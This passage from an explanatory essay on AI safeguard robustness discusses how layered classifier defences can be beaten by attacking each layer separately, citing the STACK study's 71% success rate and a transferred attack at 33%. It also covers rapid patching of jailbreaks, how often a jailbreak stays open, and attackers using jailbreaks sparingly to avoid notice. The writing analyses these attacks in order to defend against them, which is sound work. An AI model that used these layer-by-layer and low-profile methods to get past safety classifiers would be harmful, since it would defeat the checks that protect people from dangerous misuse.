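Even independent layers can fail if an attacker can work on them separately. Suppose there are three layers and each try has a 1% chance of getting past any given layer. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt worked needs a million tries on average, while one who can solve each layer separately and combine the solutions needs about 300.

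McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, tested this with classifiers placed before and after an open model. On a set of clearly harmful requests, their best ordinary attack never succeeded against the whole system, but an attack that targeted the layers separately succeeded 71% of the time. This was despite a generous setting for the defences, which were allowed to refuse 15% of harmless requests.

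In that experiment, the attacker could see which layer had blocked each attempt. A company can hide this by giving the same refusal in every case. But an attack the team developed entirely on a different set of safeguards still succeeded 33% of the time, so hiding the information would not have been enough.

Commercial systems may do better than this one, which used fairly small open models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 resisted FAR.AI's paid search for universal jailbreaks, but that search didn't adapt to the models' responses, so it didn't attack their layers of defense one by one.

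### Repair faster than discovery

A flaw can also do little damage if the developer fixes it soon after someone finds it. According to *Rapid Response* (2024), which studies how to block new jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples, this requires the developer to notice a new jailbreak before attackers use it much, update the system quickly, and be able to tolerate a few failures in the meantime. The fix also has to cover variations of the attack, which some methods in the study did better than others.

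Suppose attackers find a new jailbreak every 30 days on average, at random times. If the developer takes three days to notice and fix each one, at least one will be open about 10% of the time. If it takes 30 days, at least one will be open 63% of the time.

KataGo's developers were too slow by this standard. Their repairs took months, while Tseng and colleagues could train a new adversary in about two weeks on 100 graphics processors. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 within weeks of the Amazon jailbreak, but the company knew exactly what to fix, and no one could use the model for most of that time.

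An attacker who uses a jailbreak sparingly is much harder for the developer to notice. For spam or minor fraud, that restraint also limits the damage, because the attacker needs many successes to profit. But someone who wants instructions for a dangerous weapon may need only one working jailbreak for one afternoon. Fixing it the next day would be too late to stop that person, though it would protect against later attackers.
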